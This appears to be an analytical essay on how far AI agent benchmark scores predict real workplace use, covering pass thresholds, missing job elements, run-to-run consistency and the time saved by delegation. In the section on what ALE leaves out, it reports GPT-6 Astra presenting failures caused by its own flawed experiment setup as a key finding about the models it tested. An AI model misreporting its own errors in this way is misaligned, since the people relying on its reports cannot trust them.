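Changing the pass mark alone can move an agent from near-certain success to near-certain failure. Suppose a rubric has 40 items and the agent has a 90% chance of meeting each one, independently. Its average score is 90% whatever the pass mark, but its pass rate is about 98% if the mark is 80%, 22% if the mark is 95%, and 1.5% if every item must be right. Surge's tax test uses the 95% mark, so a low score there doesn't mean that agents got most of each assignment wrong. ALE's full pass rate is closest to the standard that requires every item to be right.

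A researcher testing whether an agent can work alone should choose a high pass mark, because a tax return with one serious error may be unusable. A lower mark makes sense if someone will edit the result.

An MIT study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), used a lower standard. It collected more than 60,000 ratings from experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based tasks. According to Fortune (2026), the scale ran from 1 to 9, and a 7 meant "minimally sufficient", or usable without edits. Models from late 2025 scored at least 7 on about 65% of the tasks.

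The MIT study's figure is the same as GPT-6.2 Astra's average on Epoch's tasks, but it measures something different. An employer could have used about two-thirds of the results in the MIT study as they were, whereas Astra met about two-thirds of the requirements on Epoch's tasks and produced nothing an employer could have used without more work. Hong and colleagues write that a 65% score "is still a failed task". Such a score also doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because the requirements it meets may be the easy ones.

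### What ALE leaves out

Before an agent begins an ALE task, other people have decided what it must deliver and what it will need. Code can't grade the task fairly without this preparation, but the preparation is a large part of many jobs. In the injection-mold task, someone has already decided that the mold needs a simulation and chosen which figures to report. An engineer at the plant might first have to work out whether the mold is the problem.

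Epoch's tasks include more decisions of this kind, and agents handled them poorly. Hong and colleagues found that agents could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to respond that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models rather than as a mistake in its own setup. A program that checked only that the report existed and that its numbers matched the logs would have passed the report.

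Requests at work are also often unclear, and employees ask questions until they know what the other person wants. In ALE, as in GDPval and RLI, the agent gets one fixed description and nobody answers questions. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles with the question "what did the user want me to do". This is one commentator's judgment, but Astra has the best pass rate on ALE v1.1, so if it is right, an agent can lead the exam and still be frustrating to work with.

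No colleagues or clients take part in ALE, either. An auditor may spend days getting documents from a reluctant client, but an ALE agent finds them in its input folder. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged the newest models "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but noted that this standard excludes dealing with other people and leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

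Employees also have to follow their organization's rules, which ALE's isolated projects rarely involve. Surge has a separate test in which agents must follow a company handbook of about 100 pages, and the best model scored 52.3%.

Finally, ALE excludes work that nobody can check against a standard, such as training a junior colleague or deciding whether to take on a client. Human graders can assess some of this work. For example, Epoch's designers could see that a chart made by Fable 5.1 was too cluttered to communicate well, which comparing it with a reference file would not have established. Such grading is slow and expensive, which is one reason Epoch has 11 tasks and ALE has more than a thousand.

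Agents may still learn some of what ALE leaves out as quickly as they learn what it tests. Surge designed its healthcare test to make agents work out what needs doing. Fable 5, available in June, passed 11.2% of that test, and Opus 5.5, from September, passed 48.3%. On ALE's June task set, the same two models scored 25.7% and 38.2%. Surge sells training data to AI developers, so practice on similar tasks may explain some of the gain. But the results count against the idea that agents will take much longer to handle unclear assignments than well-specified ones.

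### Whether an agent that passes once will pass again

An employer who hands over a recurring task needs the agent to succeed nearly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested such consistency on 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google DeepMind-led team wrote the questions in families of four close variants and asked each one repeatedly.

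The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. But on average they got every variant right on every repeat in only 85.8% of the families of question variants, so small error rates on single questions added up to at least one error in about one family in seven. The weakest of the 18 models was consistently right on less than a fifth of the families.

These figures probably overstate how unreliable the models are at ordinary easy questions. Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, and 73% of the remaining errors were in visual perception. The questions also require a single answer rather than a long series of actions, so the exam doesn't measure agents directly.

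ALE's pass rate leaves the same question open. A rate of 46% could belong to an agent that always passes the same 46% of tasks, or to one that has a 46% chance on every task. Over four runs, the first agent would pass 46% of the tasks every time. The second would do so on only

$$0.46^4 \approx 4.5\%$$

of them. An employer could learn which tasks to give the first agent and eventually check that work lightly. The second agent's work would always need a full check.

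Codex's three runs in June give a rough idea of where real agents fall. Its mean score in each tier had a standard deviation of 2 to 3 points. If scores on different tasks vary independently, the standard deviation for a typical one of the 67 Near-Term tasks was about

$$2.5 \times \sqrt{67} \approx 20 \text{ points}.$$

That is enough to turn some passes into failures, but far less than it would be if every task scored either 0 or 100 with equal probability. Three runs are too few for a precise estimate. Sun and colleagues could answer the question much better by publishing how often each task changed from a pass to a failure.

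### A worked example of delegation

Delegating a task to an agent saves time only when the pass rate exceeds the checking time as a share of the time the task takes a person. Suppose a task takes a person 20 hours, checking an agent's version takes 3, and the person redoes every failure from scratch. At a 24% pass rate, the agent saves the person an average of 4.8 hours of work, or 1.8 hours after subtracting the 3 spent checking.

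| Pass rate | Checking takes 3 hours | Checking takes 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | Saves 1.8 hours | Loses 1.2 hours |
| 46% | Saves 6.2 hours | Saves 3.2 hours |
| 90% | Saves 15 hours | Saves 12 hours |

The first two pass rates are close to ALE's best in June and November, although those came from different task sets.

The example leaves out the agent's fee, which is tiny compared with the cost of 20 hours of professional time. It also leaves out the time someone spends writing the instructions. If that took two hours, it would more than cancel the 1.8 hours saved.

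Discarding failed work is sometimes realistic. The researcher Anson Ho, in an Epoch AI article about trying to hand over his own work, wrote that he would rather rewrite an article by Claude Opus 4.5 from scratch than repair it. Other failures are easier to fix. If the person could repair each failed result in 10 hours, delegation at a 24% pass rate with three-hour checks would save 9.4 hours instead of 1.8. That is more than the person would save if the pass rate rose to 46% but failures still had to be redone. Forecasters know a good deal about pass rates but almost nothing about repair times, which is a major gap in the evidence.

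The most doubtful assumption is that checking catches every failure and never rejects good work. Suppose the person misses one failure in ten. At a 24% pass rate, 7.6% of all the tasks would then go out wrong, and nearly a quarter of the agent's results that the person accepted would be faulty:

$$\frac{0.076}{0.24 + 0.076} \approx 24\%.$$

The time saved would appear to rise to 3.3 hours, because nobody would redo the unnoticed failures. Delegation would lose time overall if fixing each one later took more than about 44 hours. A wrong figure in an internal summary would rarely take that long to fix, but one in a mold or a tax filing easily could.

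### Assistance and replacement

ALE scores are fairly useful for forecasting assistance, where a person delegates a task and checks the result. A forecaster who also knew how long checking and repair take in an occupation could estimate when delegation would become worthwhile. In the MIT study, Mertens and colleagues found that AI more often improves gradually across many tasks than suddenly on a few, which suggests that delegation will become worthwhile gradually in many occupations.

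Assistance can reduce employment before any agent can do a whole job. With a 46% pass rate and six-hour checks, each task takes an average of 16.8 hours of human work instead of 20. If a team of 25 did only such tasks, 21 people could do the same work. The employer could cut four jobs, or keep everyone and take on more work. A forecast that no agent will replace a whole accountant by 2028 could therefore be correct even if the number of accounting jobs falls.

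Replacing a professional would require much more than passing every task. A person who spent six hours checking each result would still have 30% of the original work to do. The employer would have to trust the agent enough to stop checking, and the agent or somebody else would have to take over the parts of the job that ALE leaves out. Brand and Burnham expected that even near-perfect scores on GDPval, RLI and a third test, APEX-Agents, would change how professionals work without replacing them. Professionals would do less of the work themselves and spend more time planning, delegating and verifying, as programmers already do with coding agents.

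Tests such as Epoch's are better evidence about whether AI can replace workers, because they apply an employer's own standard and give the agent the context a new employee would have. But they still give the agent one assignment at a time. They are also small, and research and design at one organization may be unusually hard to automate.

Ho's forecasts from early 2026 give different dates for different tasks within one job. He gave a 50% chance that AI could move an article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and newsletter by mid-2028, and a 50% chance that it could analyze data and write a publishable article by late 2028 or early 2029. An agent could start saving Ho time once it could do the first task reliably. It couldn't replace him until it could do every essential task in his job, and the last one it learns to do may not be on any benchmark.
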